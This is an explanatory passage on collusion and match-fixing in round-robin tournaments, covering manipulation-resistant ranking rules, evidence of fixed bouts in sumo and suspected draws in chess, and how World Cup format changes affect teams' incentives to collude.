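The same paper introduces a rule with λ = 2. It adapts Pennock and colleagues' second rule, with scores of 1, 1/3, 1/9 and so on. Each team gets one and a half times its own score plus the scores of the teams it beat. The rule then adds a bonus for certain "blockers", the teams that beat a team with only one loss. A blocker is in a position to make such a team undefeated by throwing their match, so the bonus gives it more to lose:

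- With one once-beaten team, its blocker gets 89/36, or about 2.47.
- With two, one of them beat the other. The winner gets 13/6, and the team that beat the winner gets 17/12.
- With three, they form a cycle and each gets 7/6.

The rule divides each total by 143/12 and splits any remaining probability equally. In the four-team table, A and B each have one loss and A beat B, so A gets 13/6. C gets 17/12 for beating A. The final chances are 63/143 for A, 29/143 for B, 38/143 for C and 13/143 for D.

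Changing a result can also change who gets a bonus, so the proof has to cover every change among the once-beaten teams and their blockers. Ding and colleagues say that GPT 5.6 Sol, an AI model, helped calculate the parameters and that they verified the results themselves. They also show that this rule cannot do better than λ = 2. Whether another rule can achieve 1 ≤ λ < 2 remains open.

The table below shows all three measures for the four-team example. The gain is in percentage points, and the last column gives the smallest λ at which every pair would refuse to fix its match.

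| Rule | A | B | C | D | Largest gain | Largest ratio | λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bracket | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 33 | Unlimited | None is enough |
| King of the hill | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25 | 1.33 | None is enough |
| Death match | 50% | 28% | 17% | 6% | 33 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Scores from wins | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% | 50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Scores from wins and opponents | 32% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 46 | 1.87 | 2.17 |
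| Blocker bonus | 44% | 20% | 27% | 9% | 36 | 1.55 | 1.11 |

The blocker bonus needs the lowest λ, but it makes C more likely to win than B, even though B beat C and won twice as many matches. The problem is clearer with 20 teams. Suppose 19 of them have nine wins each against one another, and the twentieth, j, beats all of them except i. Team j then has 18 wins but only about a 15.5% chance of winning the tournament, while i has ten wins and about a 32% chance. The other 18 teams have about a 3% chance each.

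If i throws its match to j, their joint chance rises by about 52 percentage points, much more than is ever possible under the death match. The new rule is therefore a poor choice against teams with the same owner, which may care only about their combined chance. Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue insist that λ describes the teams' behaviour, so an organiser cannot choose a convenient value and expect the teams to conform to it. The death match seems safer when nothing is known about the partners. Evidence from sport suggests that a partner's willingness to lose depends heavily on what it expects in return.

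### Sumo wrestlers who need an eighth win

The best statistical evidence on what partners do comes from professional sumo, although its tournaments are not full round-robins. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn’t Everything*, studied tournaments in which 66 wrestlers had 15 bouts each, so most pairs never met. The wrestlers were competing for rank as well as the championship. A wrestler rises in rank with at least eight wins and falls with fewer. The eighth win is worth about 11 places, compared with about three for any other win, and each place is worth roughly $3,000 a year.

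A wrestler who enters the last day with seven wins and seven losses therefore has much more at stake than an opponent who already has eight wins. If the opponent throws the bout, he gives up about three places and the wrestler gains 11. The joint gain is about 2.7 times the sacrifice, so in the model, an opponent with a λ above 2.7 would refuse unless he received something in return.

Duggan and Levitt examined more than 32,000 sumo bouts between January 1989 and January 2000. If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. The actual shares were 12.2% and 26.0%. On the fifteenth and last day, wrestlers who needed one more win to reach eight beat opponents who did not about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points on the fourteenth day, and there was none on the eleventh. If match-fixing explains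 the entire last-day excess, half of these last-day bouts were fixed.

To test whether wrestlers might instead be trying harder when a win matters more, Duggan and Levitt looked at the next bout between the same two wrestlers. The one who had needed the earlier win won about seven percentage points less often than expected, and results returned to normal in the meeting after that. The sharp drop appeared only if he had won the earlier bout. A promise to return the favour would produce this pattern, whereas extra effort would not.

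Other comparisons support the same conclusion. The excess wins disappeared during three tournaments that followed press reports of match-fixing, and when the opponent was competing for a prize and so had more to lose. Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the supposedly corrupt wrestlers met, the one who needed the win had a win rate 26 percentage points higher than usual. There was no significant effect in bouts involving wrestlers named as clean.

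An opponent may also lose out of sympathy for a wrestler who faces demotion. Duggan and Levitt consider this unlikely because losing costs the opponent roughly $10,000, and the later repayment is further evidence against it. They estimate that opponents got back about two thirds of the extra wins in the next bout, too little to repay them in full. Cash may have made up the rest, but Duggan and Levitt cannot tell from their data.

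In *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, Hori and Iwamoto extended the analysis to about 390,000 bouts up to July 2012, including those of trainees. Between 2000 and January 2011, the effect was generally less than half as large as before, and the pattern of repayment was weaker. In February 2011, text messages that police had seized from wrestlers' phones provided direct proof of match-fixing. The sumo association found that 23 people had taken part and forced most of them out. From the next tournament, in May 2011, the suspicious pattern was no longer statistically detectable. Hori and Iwamoto caution that match-fixing may have become harder to detect instead of disappearing.

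The trainees also gain far more from the win that secures a winning record, their fourth, but their results show no sign of match-fixing. Hori and Iwamoto explain this with a model in which a wrestler can offer money or a loss in a later bout in exchange for a win. Trainees have little money and seldom meet the same opponent in the next tournament, so they have little to offer. Most of their bouts also pair wrestlers with equal records, which makes a deal less likely to benefit both.

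The sumo results support the idea that partners weigh their own losses, but they do not show that λ is fixed. A wrestler who sells a bout may be entirely selfish and expect to be paid. He might refuse the same deal if he was unlikely to meet the opponent again or if reporters were watching. Rules designed for partly selfish teams therefore lose much of their protection when the teams can make reliable side payments.

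### Soviet draws in chess

The 1962 Candidates Tournament was a round-robin that decided who would challenge the world chess champion. Afterwards, Bobby Fischer accused the Soviet players Tigran Petrosian, Efim Geller, Paul Keres and Viktor Korchnoi of arranging draws with one another. According to *Did the Soviets Collude Against Bobby Fischer?*, he also accused Korchnoi of deliberately losing to the other three. Petrosian won the tournament.

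The two accusations involve very different sacrifices. A player who deliberately loses gives up a full point to help someone else win. Two players who agree to a draw get half a point each and can save their energy for other opponents, so even quite selfish players might accept. The model behind λ holds all other results fixed, so it leaves out the effect of this saved energy, which is the main benefit of agreeing to a draw.

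In *Did the Soviets collude?*, Moul and Nye (2009) used games played between 1940 and 1978 to test the claim about draws. The results were consistent with an agreement among Soviet players to draw with one another, and inconsistent with normal competition between them. Moul and Nye then simulated the period's five Candidates tournaments, all of which Soviet players won. The probability of such a sweep was 60% with collusion and 25% without it. In 2006, WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel* quoted a wider gap from an earlier draft, with more than three in four for collusion and less than one in four without it.

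With the published figures, the sweep is only 2.4 times as likely with collusion as without it. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should put the probability of collusion at about 71% on that evidence alone. The pattern of draws is more informative, but it also has innocent explanations. Strong players of similar ability often draw, and those who know one another's style well may see little point in taking risks. Two tired players can also settle for a draw without agreeing to it beforehand.

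Moul and Nye also used games from Soviet national championships to help separate these explanations. The same players met there, but had no foreign rivals to save their strength for. If familiarity or caution alone explained the draws, draws should have been about as common in those championships. The comparison isn't perfect, because the prizes differed and a player may take fewer risks when more is at stake. The case for collusion is therefore less conclusive than in sumo, where researchers could trace the repayment from one bout to the next and the police later found the messages.

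## Larger coalitions, uncertain matches and several prizes

The additive bound of one third applies to two partners who know every other result and want only the title. But a club or country may enter more than two teams, partners may have to agree on a fix before the other matches are played, and many competitions reward more than first place. Larger coalitions can gain more than a pair, uncertainty reduces the gain, and with suitable prizes no coalition can gain.

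### Three or more partners

Suppose 2k − 1 teams stand in a circle and each beats the next k − 1. Each team and the k − 1 teams that beat it form a group of k that can make that team undefeated. There are 2k − 1 such groups, one for each team, and each team belongs to k of them, so the groups' joint chances of winning the title add up to k. Some group therefore has a joint chance of at most k/(2k − 1). Under any Condorcet-consistent rule, it can raise that chance to one, a gain of at least (k − 1)/(2k − 1).

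This lower bound is 1/3 for pairs, 2/5 for three teams and 3/7 for four, and it approaches 1/2 as k grows. For three teams, the table of results matches the five-way tie in the 2023 World Baseball Classic. If a Condorcet-consistent rule had decided a title in that pool, some group of three teams could have raised their joint chance of winning it by at least 40 percentage points.

The rules that best resist manipulation by pairs do much worse against large coalitions. In a 20-team table where only kryptonite beats superman, superman wins with probability 90% under both the death match and the king of the hill. If the other 18 teams all deliberately lose to kryptonite, it becomes undefeated, and the combined chance that one of those 19 teams wins rises by 90 percentage points. Schvartzman and colleagues show that the possible gain also approaches 100 points under the random bracket.

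### No rule can hold every coalition to one half

Schneider and colleagues conjectured that some rule achieves the lower bound of (k − 1)/(2k − 1), which would keep every coalition's gain below one half. Schvartzman and colleagues proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule can limit the gain to one half for coalitions of every size. Their proof uses the optimal lottery that defines the bipartisan set.

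If such a rule existed, we could take any table and replace each team with a group of 2z − 1 copies arranged in a circle, where each copy beats the next z − 1. Applying the rule to this larger table and adding up the chances of winning within each group would give a rule for the original table. This rule would have the same guarantee, because a coalition of original teams corresponds to a coalition of all their copies.

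One copy of team i can become undefeated with the help of all the copies of i's dominators and the z − 1 copies of i that beat it. This coalition must already have a joint chance of at least one half, or it could gain more than the rule allows. Some z neighbouring copies of i have at most z/(2z − 1) of their group's total chance, so

(chance of i's dominators) + z/(2z − 1) × (chance of i) ≥ 1/2.

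As z grows, the fraction approaches one half. In the limit, the teams that beat i must together be at least as likely to win as the teams that i beat. Only the optimal lottery meets this condition for every team. So if any rule could hold all coalitions to one half, the optimal lottery would too.

A six-team table shows that it does not:

| Team | Beats | Chance | Chance if L loses to N |
|---|---|---|---|
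| L | M, N, Y, Z | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| M | N, X, Z | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| N | X, Y | 0 | 1/3 |
| X | L | 1/3 | 0 |
| Y | M, X | 1/9 | 0 |
| Z | N, X, Y | 1/9 | 0 |

If L throws its match to N, then L, M and N form a cycle, and each of the other teams beats only one of them. The chance that one of L, M and N wins the tournament rises from 4/9 to 1, a gain of 5/9, although none of them is undefeated. Schvartzman and colleagues used a computer search to find a six-team example with the same gain.

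They calculate that 313 copies of each team are enough for the proof, so with 1,878 teams, no Condorcet-consistent rule can limit coalitions of up to 939 teams to a gain of one half. No real league is that large, and they describe the result as mainly of theoretical interest. Their searches with up to seven teams found many rules that seemed to keep the gain within one half, so the conjecture could still be true for coalitions of a realistic size.

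### A bound for coalitions of every size

Under the optimal lottery, a team and the teams that beat it always have a combined chance of winning of at least one half, so a coalition that makes one of its members undefeated raises its chance by at most one half. Other fixes, like the one by L, M and N, can gain more. Schvartzman and colleagues limit the gains from both kinds of fix by mixing two lotteries. If no team is undefeated, their rule uses the optimal lottery with probability 2/3 and otherwise draws lots among all the teams.

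A coalition that can make a member undefeated then has, before any fix, a chance of winning of at least 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so it gains at most 2/3. Any other fix affects only the optimal lottery, which the rule uses with probability 2/3, so the gain is again at most 2/3. On the four-team table, A, B and C each have a 11/36 chance of winning, and D has a 1/12 chance.

However, the rule is not monotone. In one of their examples, a team raises its chance under the optimal lottery from 20% to 33% by throwing a match, and the mixture preserves part of this gain. Protection against very large conspiracies does not seem worth giving single teams a reason to lose. It is also unknown how far below 2/3 a rule could go.

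### The death match against three teams

Dinev and Weinberg proved that three teams can gain at most 31/60 under the death match, or about 52 percentage points. They correctly credit the rule and its bound for pairs to Ding and Weinberg, whereas Ding and colleagues cite Dinev and Weinberg for the pair bound. (Kimberly Ding wrote the 2021 paper with Weinberg, and Ke Ding is an author of the 2026 one.)

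The worst case has five teams. The partners are U, V and W, and the outsiders are G and H. U beats V and W, V beats W, and W beats both outsiders. G beats H, and both outsiders beat U and V. If U and V throw their matches to W, it becomes undefeated. To find the partners' chance without the fix, we can look at who goes out first:

| First team out | Probability | Partners' chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
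| V | 3/10 | 2/3 |
| U | 2/10 | 2/3 |
| W | 2/10 | 0 |
| H | 2/10 | 1/2 |
| G | 1/10 | 1/2 |

If W is eliminated, G is undefeated. In every other case, the remaining teams form a copy of the four-team table, whose chances we already know. The partners' total chance is 29/60, so the fix adds 31/60.

To show that no table is worse, Dinev and Weinberg count the number m of matches that the partners lost to outsiders. If the death match draws one of these matches first, only two partners remain, and they can gain at most one third. If it first draws a match between outsiders or one that a partner won against an outsider, all three partners remain and the same argument applies. Combining these cases with the three matches among the partners limits the gain to at most (m + 7)/(3(m + 3)), which is at most one half when m is five or more. They check the smaller values of m separately, and the maximum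 of 31/60 occurs when two outsiders each beat two partners.

Entering extra copies of a team does not help under the death match. Fixing matches among the copies leaves their joint chance of winning unchanged, and unless the original team is undefeated, that chance approaches zero as the number of copies grows. For example, in the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, A's chance is 1/3, but ten copies of A have a joint chance of only about 15%. A copy can win only if B knocks out C, and with ten copies, one is likely to knock out B first.

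### A better bound for three teams

*On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) reduced the limit for three teams to one half. Its rule is monotone and has a limit of one third for pairs. The rule favours groups of two or three teams that could make one of their members undefeated, which means a team with one loss and the team that beat it, or a team with two losses and the two teams that beat it.

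For six or more teams with no undefeated team, the rule works as follows:

- If two or three teams have one loss, they and the teams that beat them always make three teams in total. Each gets a chance of 1/3.
- If only one team has one loss, it and the team that beat it get 1/3 each. Any other team in a group of three gets 1/9, and the remaining teams share what is left equally.
- If every team has at least two losses, each team in a group of three gets 1/6, and the remaining teams share what is left equally.

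If two teams that lose to everyone above them join the four-team table, the rule gives A, B and C a 1/3 chance each.

The figure of 1/6 is possible because at most six teams can belong to these groups of three when every team has at least two losses. Each group then has a joint chance of one half, so it gains at most one half by making a member undefeated. The chances are also low enough that no other coalition can gain more than one half by creating such a group.

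The rule would be hard to accept in a league. If every team has lost at least three matches, the rule picks the winner at random from all the teams, so the bottom team has the same chance as the leader. This would happen often in a 20-team league.

In September 2026, Ding and colleagues still listed one half as the best upper bound for three teams, while the lower bound is 2/5. Mikšaník and colleagues suggest a way to narrow the gap. Suppose someone found a rule for 25 teams that always chose from the top cycle and had a bound of 2/5 for three partners. For a larger field, the organisers could split the teams at random into 25 equal groups, adding dummy teams that lose to every real team if needed. They would then draw a finalist from each group's top cycle and apply the rule to the finalists. The three partners would usually be in different groups, and the bound for the larger field would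 be 0.496. However, 25 teams have about 10⁹⁰ possible tables, too many to check one by one.

### When partners cannot foresee the results

Ding and Weinberg also study matches with independent, uncertain results, in which no team's chance of winning is above 1/2 + ε. When ε is zero, every match is a coin toss, and when it is 1/2, a result can be certain. They prove that under the death match or the random bracket, two teams can gain at most

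ε/3 + 2ε²/3,

and that no Condorcet-consistent rule has a lower limit for any ε.

| Favourite's highest chance in a match | Largest gain for a pair |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 4 points |
| 75% | 12.5 points |
| 90% | 24 points |
| 100% | 33.3 points |

For the death match, the formula is the product of three upper bounds. The partners' match has at most a one-third chance of being drawn before its result stops mattering. The fix then changes the result with probability at most 1/2 + ε, since the match might have gone the desired way anyway. If it does, the surviving partner's chance of winning the title is at most 2ε higher than the other's would have been.

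Three teams are enough to reach the limit. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 60% each, and the organisers draw lots if the results form a cycle. Each team has a one-third chance of the title. If A agrees to lose to B, B is undefeated whenever it also beats C, which happens 60% of the time. C is undefeated 24% of the time, and the results form a cycle the other 16%. The chance that A or B wins the title is then 60% + 2/3 × 16%, or about 70.7%, a gain of 4 points. If A and B had known beforehand that B would beat C and C would beat A, the same fix would have raised their joint chance from 80% to 100%, a gain of 20 points.

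An organiser could therefore reduce the gain by scheduling matches between teams with the same owner early. If these teams meet in the last round, they may already know every other result, and the limit returns to one third. Early scheduling helps less when there are strong favourites, as the 24-point gain at 90% shows.

### Prizes that fall in equal steps

Organisers who award prize money for every position can avoid the problem entirely. The method is a version of the king of the hill that ranks all the teams. It picks a team at random, places the teams that beat it above it and the teams that lost to it below it, and repeats the process within each of the two groups. On the four-team table, the first pick determines the order:

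| First pick | Final order |
|---|---|
| A | C, A, B, D |
| B | A, B, D, C |
| C | B, D, C, A |
| D | A, B, D, C |

A and B finish second on average, and C and D third. In general, a team's average position is n minus its number of wins. The final order can contradict a result only when the picked team is placed between two teams that form a cycle with it. If the picked team lost to u and beat v, u finishes above v even if v beat u. But each of the three teams in a cycle is equally likely to be the one picked, so each is as likely to gain a place from the cycle as to lose one.

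If the prizes fall in equal steps, such as $3,000, $2,000, $1,000 and nothing, each win is worth exactly $1,000 on average. When two partners in a coalition of any size fix a match between themselves, one gains a win and the other loses one, so the coalition's expected total does not change. Throwing matches to outsiders reduces the total.

Equal steps are not enough if the organisers rank teams only by wins and tied teams share the prizes. On the four-team table, C and D would then share $1,000. If D threw its match to C, then A, B and C would tie with two wins each and receive $2,000 each, so C and D would double their joint winnings.

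The result depends on an extra win having the same value for every team. When only the champion gets a prize, one more win can make a team champion while its partner gives up little or nothing by losing. Sumo was similarly unbalanced because the eighth win was worth far more than any other. For other prize schedules that never give a larger prize to a lower position, the same ranking method limits a pair's gain to one third of the top prize. No Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee a lower limit.

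An organiser who wants equal steps could also pay a fixed amount per win, which gives the same expected payments without a lottery. But in a 20-team league, the runner-up's prize would be about 95% of the champion's, a gap that many organisers would consider too small a reward for winning. Money also cannot remove the motive to fix matches for a title, a medal or a place in another competition, which organisers cannot divide into equal steps.

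## Matches whose result suits both teams

Football groups usually award three points for a win and one for a draw, and send more than one team to the next stage. A single result can therefore let both teams in a match advance at the expense of a team that is not playing. This makes it easier for two teams to agree to fix a match than when they are competing for a single title, which only one of them can win.

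Suppose two teams advance from a group of four. A beat C and drew with D, while B beat D and drew with C. A and B have four points each, C and D have one each, and the last matches are A against B and C against D. If A and B draw, they finish with five points, which neither C nor D can reach. If one of them loses, it stays on four points, and the winner of the other match would also have four and could finish above it on goal difference. If only qualification matters, neither A nor B gives up anything by drawing, so even wholly selfish teams would agree to draw, perhaps without communicating.

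### Two matches, 44 years apart

Goal margins can create the same opportunity when a draw does not suit both teams. At the 1982 World Cup, a win earned two points, and the top two in each group advanced. Algeria and Chile played their last match the day before West Germany met Austria in the Spanish city of Gijón. Chater, Arrondel and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing match-fixing*, give the standings before kick-off:

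| Team | Matches played | Points | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2 | 4 | +3 |
| Algeria | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| West Germany | 2 | 2 | +2 |
| Chile | 3 | 0 | −5 |

A draw or a defeat against Austria would eliminate West Germany. If West Germany won, it would be level with Austria and Algeria on four points, and goal difference would separate them. A win by one or two goals would eliminate Algeria, a win by three would leave Austria and Algeria level on goal difference too, and a win by four or more would eliminate Austria. West Germany scored in the first ten minutes or so, and the teams then almost stopped playing for the remaining 80. The match ended 1–0, and West Germany and Austria advanced.

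On 27 June 2026, Austria played Algeria in the last round of another World Cup group. This time the eight best third-placed teams from the 12 groups also advanced, and Iran, which had finished its matches the day before, could still be one of them. A draw would send Austria and Algeria through and eliminate Iran. If either team won, the loser would fall behind Iran and be eliminated instead. According to AP's *Austria, Algeria trade goals in stoppage time, both advance at World Cup*, both teams knew this at kick-off.

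Austria and Algeria drew 3–3. Austria led twice, and Algeria equalised both times. At 2–2 Algeria kept possession and seemed content to let time run out, but Riyad Mahrez then scored with about a minute of stoppage time left. That result would have eliminated Austria, but Sasa Kalajdzic equalised moments later.

Mahrez's goal is good evidence against an agreement to draw, because it would have eliminated Austria. Algeria also did not need the goal. A win would have lifted Algeria to second place and a match against Spain, the European champions, while third place meant playing Switzerland. But the slow passing at 2–2 suggests that Algeria was satisfied with the score for a while, which is all that tacit collusion requires. *Risk of Collusion* (Guyon, 2020) describes tacit collusion as a situation in which two teams like the current score and make little or no effort to attack.

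The six goals therefore make a deal unlikely, but the incentive may still have had an effect. Chater and colleagues point out that spectators cannot prove tacit collusion, and that teams that reach a convenient result honestly cannot prove their innocence. They conclude that organisers should try to remove the opportunity to collude, because suspicion alone does harm.

### Four kinds of match

Researchers measure these opportunities by classifying matches before they start. *Beyond Round Robin* (Devriesere, Goossens and Spieksma, 2025) distinguishes four types of match by what each team can still win or lose, which in a World Cup group is a place in the next stage.

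- **Stakeless:** no remaining result can change either team's prize. Belgium and England had both qualified before they met in 2018.
- **Asymmetric:** exactly one team still has something at stake. In 2022, France had already qualified when it played Tunisia, which could still advance by winning.
- **Collusive:** both teams have something at stake, and some result guarantees each of them the best prize it can still get. Germany and the United States met in 2014 with four points each, while the other two teams in their group had one.
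- **Competitive:** both teams have something at stake, and no result guarantees both of them their best prize.

The labels describe only the teams' incentives, so teams in a match labelled collusive may still play honestly. Asymmetric matches carry a different risk, because the team that needs the result may try to bribe the one that doesn't, as sumo wrestlers seem to have done to get their eighth win.

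After two rounds, a four-team group can be in 15 situations, depending on the points and the remaining fixtures. Csató and Gyimesi show that if two teams advance and goal difference is the first tie-break, the only situation with a collusive match is the one described above, in which two teams with four points meet and the other two have one each. In their simulations of the World Cups from 2010 to 2022, 1.1% of last-round matches were collusive, 13.6% stakeless, 26.8% asymmetric and 58.5% competitive.

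### From certainty to probability

The definition of a collusive match requires a guarantee, but teams often settle for a result that is very likely to be enough. In the last round of one 2022 group, Argentina played Poland and Saudi Arabia played Mexico. Both matches were competitive by the definition above, since any of the four teams could still go out. Csató and Gyimesi's simulations show how different the incentives were:

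| Team | Points before the match | Chance of advancing after 0–0 | Gain from winning instead | Loss from losing instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 3 | 72% | 28 | 72 |
| Poland | 4 | 100% | 0 | 69 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3 | 26% | 74 | 26 |
| Mexico | 1 | 0% | 58 | 0 |

The last two columns are in percentage points. Argentina and Poland both had much more to lose from conceding than to gain from scoring, while Saudi Arabia and Mexico both needed to attack.

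The probabilistic model turns this comparison into a classification. If Pᵢ(result) is team i's chance of the prize after a given result, its possible gain and loss are

Gᵢ = Pᵢ(m–0) − Pᵢ(0–0) and Lᵢ = Pᵢ(0–0) − Pᵢ(0–m).

The simulation draws the margin m at random, with larger wins more likely for stronger teams. It also plays out every other match that takes place at the same time or later. A team is indifferent if neither G nor L exceeds 2%. Otherwise the model expects it to attack if G is at least as large as L, and to defend if L is larger. The two teams' incentives together give six types of match:

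| | Opponent indifferent | Opponent defends | Opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team indifferent** | Unimportant | Defensive asymmetric | Offensive asymmetric |
| **Team defends** | Defensive asymmetric | Defensive | Antagonistic |
| **Team attacks** | Offensive asymmetric | Antagonistic | Offensive |

Argentina against Poland was a defensive match, the type in which teams are most tempted to collude tacitly. Argentina still won 2–0, and Poland advanced on goal difference.

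Borac Banja Luka and Omonia drew 0–0 in December 2024 in the Conference League, a European club competition. This is what the model in *A probabilistic match classification model for low-scoring sports* would suggest. Csató and Gyimesi (2026) calculate that a goalless draw would give Borac a 100% chance of staying in the competition and Omonia a 98% chance, while losing 1–0 would reduce these chances to 50% and 29%, respectively. The match was not collusive in the strict sense, because Omonia could still have gone out after a draw.

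In the simulated World Cups, 3.1% of last-round matches were defensive, and two thirds of those were competitive by the strict definition. Counting only guaranteed results therefore misses most of the matches in which both teams should play safe.

The probabilistic model seems a better guide to how teams will play than the strict definitions. Under the strict definitions, England still had something at stake against Wales in 2022, even though losing would have lowered its chances by less than two percentage points. Devriesere and colleagues prefer the strict definitions because a probabilistic model needs an arbitrary cut-off, and the 2% threshold is a convention.

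Both approaches assume that teams care only about the prize and not about their exact position, which can hide a shared interest. When Denmark and France drew 0–0 in 2018, France had already qualified, so both approaches count the match as asymmetric. But the draw secured first place for France and gave Denmark the point it needed. Denmark's coach said afterwards that "we would have been stupid to open up a lot of space", and Guyon counts the match as tacit collusion. The probabilistic model also calculates incentives only at 0–0, although they can change with every goal in either match.

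### Three changes to the World Cup

FIFA changed three rules at once for the 2026 World Cup. The number of teams rose from 32 to 48, the eight best third-placed teams joined the top two from each group in the knockout stage, and results between tied teams replaced goal difference as the first tie-break. Csató and Gyimesi simulated the last round as the rules changed one at a time:

| Change | Main effect on last-round matches |
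|---|---|
| 48 teams | About one match in eight goes from antagonistic to unimportant |
| Third-placed qualifiers | Antagonistic matches fall by more than 15 percentage points, and most of the increase is in offensive matches |
| Head-to-head tie-break | Unimportant matches rise by about 5.6 percentage points, mainly at the expense of offensive asymmetric ones |

Together, the changes raised the share of unimportant matches from less than 20% to almost 40%. The share of offensive matches at least tripled from about 5%. The share of defensive matches rose from 3.1% to about 4.7%, which makes it likely that at least one of the 24 last-round matches will be defensive.

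The larger field widened the gaps between teams, so the chance that two teams in a group would both win their first two matches rose from 7.8% to 20%. Under the old qualification rules, that left teams with nothing to play for in either remaining match. Admitting third-placed teams partly fixed this, because a team that had lost twice could still advance by winning its last match.

The head-to-head rule settles positions earlier than goal difference does. If a team has six points and has beaten its only remaining rival, which has three, the rival can still draw level on points but can no longer finish higher. The rule also eliminates weak teams sooner. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A quiet World Cup rule change could become a loud controversy* (2026) reports that Haiti was out after losing to Brazil but would have survived under goal difference. Six One Five Soccer's *Head to head is the wrong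 tiebreaker for the World Cup* counts five teams that went out before the last round for this reason. Cyprus Mail's *Head to head rule brings early winners and losers* (2026) notes that some teams had already won their groups after two matches, which no team had done in 2022.

Head-to-head tie-breaks can also make collusion possible. At the 2004 European Championship, Denmark and Sweden had four points each when they met in their last group match. Italy had two, after drawing 0–0 with Denmark and 1–1 with Sweden, and its last opponent was Bulgaria, which had none. If Italy won and Denmark drew with Sweden, all three teams would have five points. Since the matches among them would all be draws, the goals scored in those matches would decide the ranking. After a 2–2 draw, Sweden would have three such goals, Denmark two and Italy one, so Italy would be eliminated however heavily it beat Bulgaria.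 If overall goal difference had been the tie-break instead, a large enough win would have put Italy ahead of Denmark.

The match ended 2–2. Guyon writes that both teams seemed to attack without restraint, but Italians still suspected a fix. In their probabilistic model paper, Csató and Gyimesi cite Csató's finding that the head-to-head rule raised the probability of collusion opportunities at the 2024 European Championship by at least 11 percentage points, and that no fixed order of matches could prevent this. Of the three changes to the World Cup, the head-to-head rule has the weakest case and would be the easiest to reverse.

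The effect of third-placed qualifiers is less clear. Csató and Gyimesi consider them good for the last round because they produce more offensive matches. But they also summarise *Formats shape incentives*, in which Medina (2026) found that uncompetitive last-round matches nearly doubled between 2022 and 2026 and attributed this to third-placed qualifiers as well as the head-to-head rule. Chater and colleagues report that group matches at the European Championship averaged more than 2.5 goals between 1996 and 2012, when half of the teams advanced. The average was 1.92 in 2016, when two thirds advanced for the first time. However, that is only one tournament, and it also had eight more teams than the earlier ones.

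The Independent makes a different objection, about the first two rounds, which cannot be tested by studying only the last one. After losing its first match in 2022, Argentina was immediately under pressure to win the next two. Argentina in 1990 and Italy in 1994 also lost their opening matches, but third-placed teams could advance in those years, and both went through with one win and one draw. The possibility of advancing in third place may make the last round livelier but the first two less tense.

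Letting third-placed teams qualify also makes it more likely that a draw will suit both teams. Herald Business describes the typical case, in which two teams with three points each draw and reach four, which should be enough to qualify even in third place. Medina's historical data suggest that teams respond to such incentives. In past World Cups and European Championships, draws were significantly more frequent when they benefited both teams, and betting odds reflected this. Two cautious teams could produce this pattern without any agreement, but the result would be the same for the team that is eliminated.

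### Simultaneous matches and the order of fixtures

FIFA responded to the match in Gijón by scheduling the last two matches in each group to start at the same time. In 1982, simultaneous matches would have made the 1–0 result risky for Austria. Before the last round, Algeria had two points and a goal difference of −1. A 1–0 loss would have eliminated Austria if Algeria had beaten Chile by four goals.

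Simultaneous matches work well against deals that depend on goal margins. In Chater and colleagues' simulations of groups of four, the only collusive matches left were those in which a draw suited both teams. Simultaneous kick-offs cannot prevent these, because two teams with four points each don't need to know the score in the other match.

Starting a group's last matches at the same time does not help when teams from different groups compete for the same places. Before Iran's last match, against Egypt, The Standard's *Ghosts of Gijon linger as new World Cup format encourages collusion* reported that a draw could benefit both sides, but that a point would only "likely" be enough for Iran. Austria and Algeria played a day later and knew exactly what they needed. Medina found that teams in the groups that finish later are more tempted to play for a convenient result. Starting the last matches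 in all 12 groups together would remove this advantage, but at a high commercial cost.

Changing the order of fixtures costs much less. Chater and colleagues ranked the four teams in a group by strength and simulated each possible last round 15,000 times under the old World Cup rules:

| Last-round matches, by strength | Competitive | Collusive | At least one team indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st v 4th, 2nd v 3rd | 63% | 0.9% | 36% |
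| 1st v 3rd, 2nd v 4th | 59% | 1.3% | 39% |
| 1st v 2nd, 3rd v 4th | 43% | 1.8% | 56% |

The worst match order for a group leaves the match between the two best teams until last. Both have already played the weaker teams by then, so they have often qualified, and the other two are often out. FIFA drew the order at random for the World Cups from 1998 to 2018, and 14 of the 48 groups got the worst one. Choosing the best order halves the share of collusive matches, although they were already rare. The larger benefit is that fewer teams have nothing to play for. Awarding four points for a win instead of three made no visible difference.

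*Increasing competitiveness by imbalanced groups* (2025), also by Csató and Gyimesi, proposes a more radical change for a 48-team World Cup: making the groups deliberately unequal in strength. In their simulations, this substantially reduced the share of stakeless matches for the 16 strongest teams, and the strongest teams also played 8–9% fewer matches. Vong's remedy for deliberate losing, letting only the group winners advance, would also mean that no result could send both teams through, but it would create more stakeless matches.

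### Groups of three

FIFA originally planned to divide the 48 teams into 16 groups of three, with two advancing from each. One team would always be idle during the last match, as Algeria was in 1982. If A plays the first two matches, B and C know exactly which results will eliminate it. Guyon shows that such a result exists in three cases:

- A has one draw and one loss. If B and C draw, both finish above A.
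- A has two draws. If B and C draw with enough goals, all three teams have two points and A has scored the fewest goals.
- A has one win and one loss, and its goal difference is zero or negative.

In the last case, one of the two teams can sometimes lose and still win the group. Suppose A beat B 1–0 and lost 2–0 to C. If B now beats C 1–0, all three have three points, with goal differences of +1 for C, 0 for B and −1 for A.

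If the teams are equally strong and a quarter of matches are drawn, collusion is possible in about 42% of groups. For a more realistic group, with a strong, a middling and a weak team, Guyon estimates the risk at about 15% if the strongest team plays the first two matches and about 50% otherwise. That means two or three groups per tournament with the better schedule and about eight with the others. The better schedule reduces the risk because the strongest team has usually qualified before the last match, which it doesn't play. However, it is then the only team that collusion can eliminate, which is arguably unfair.

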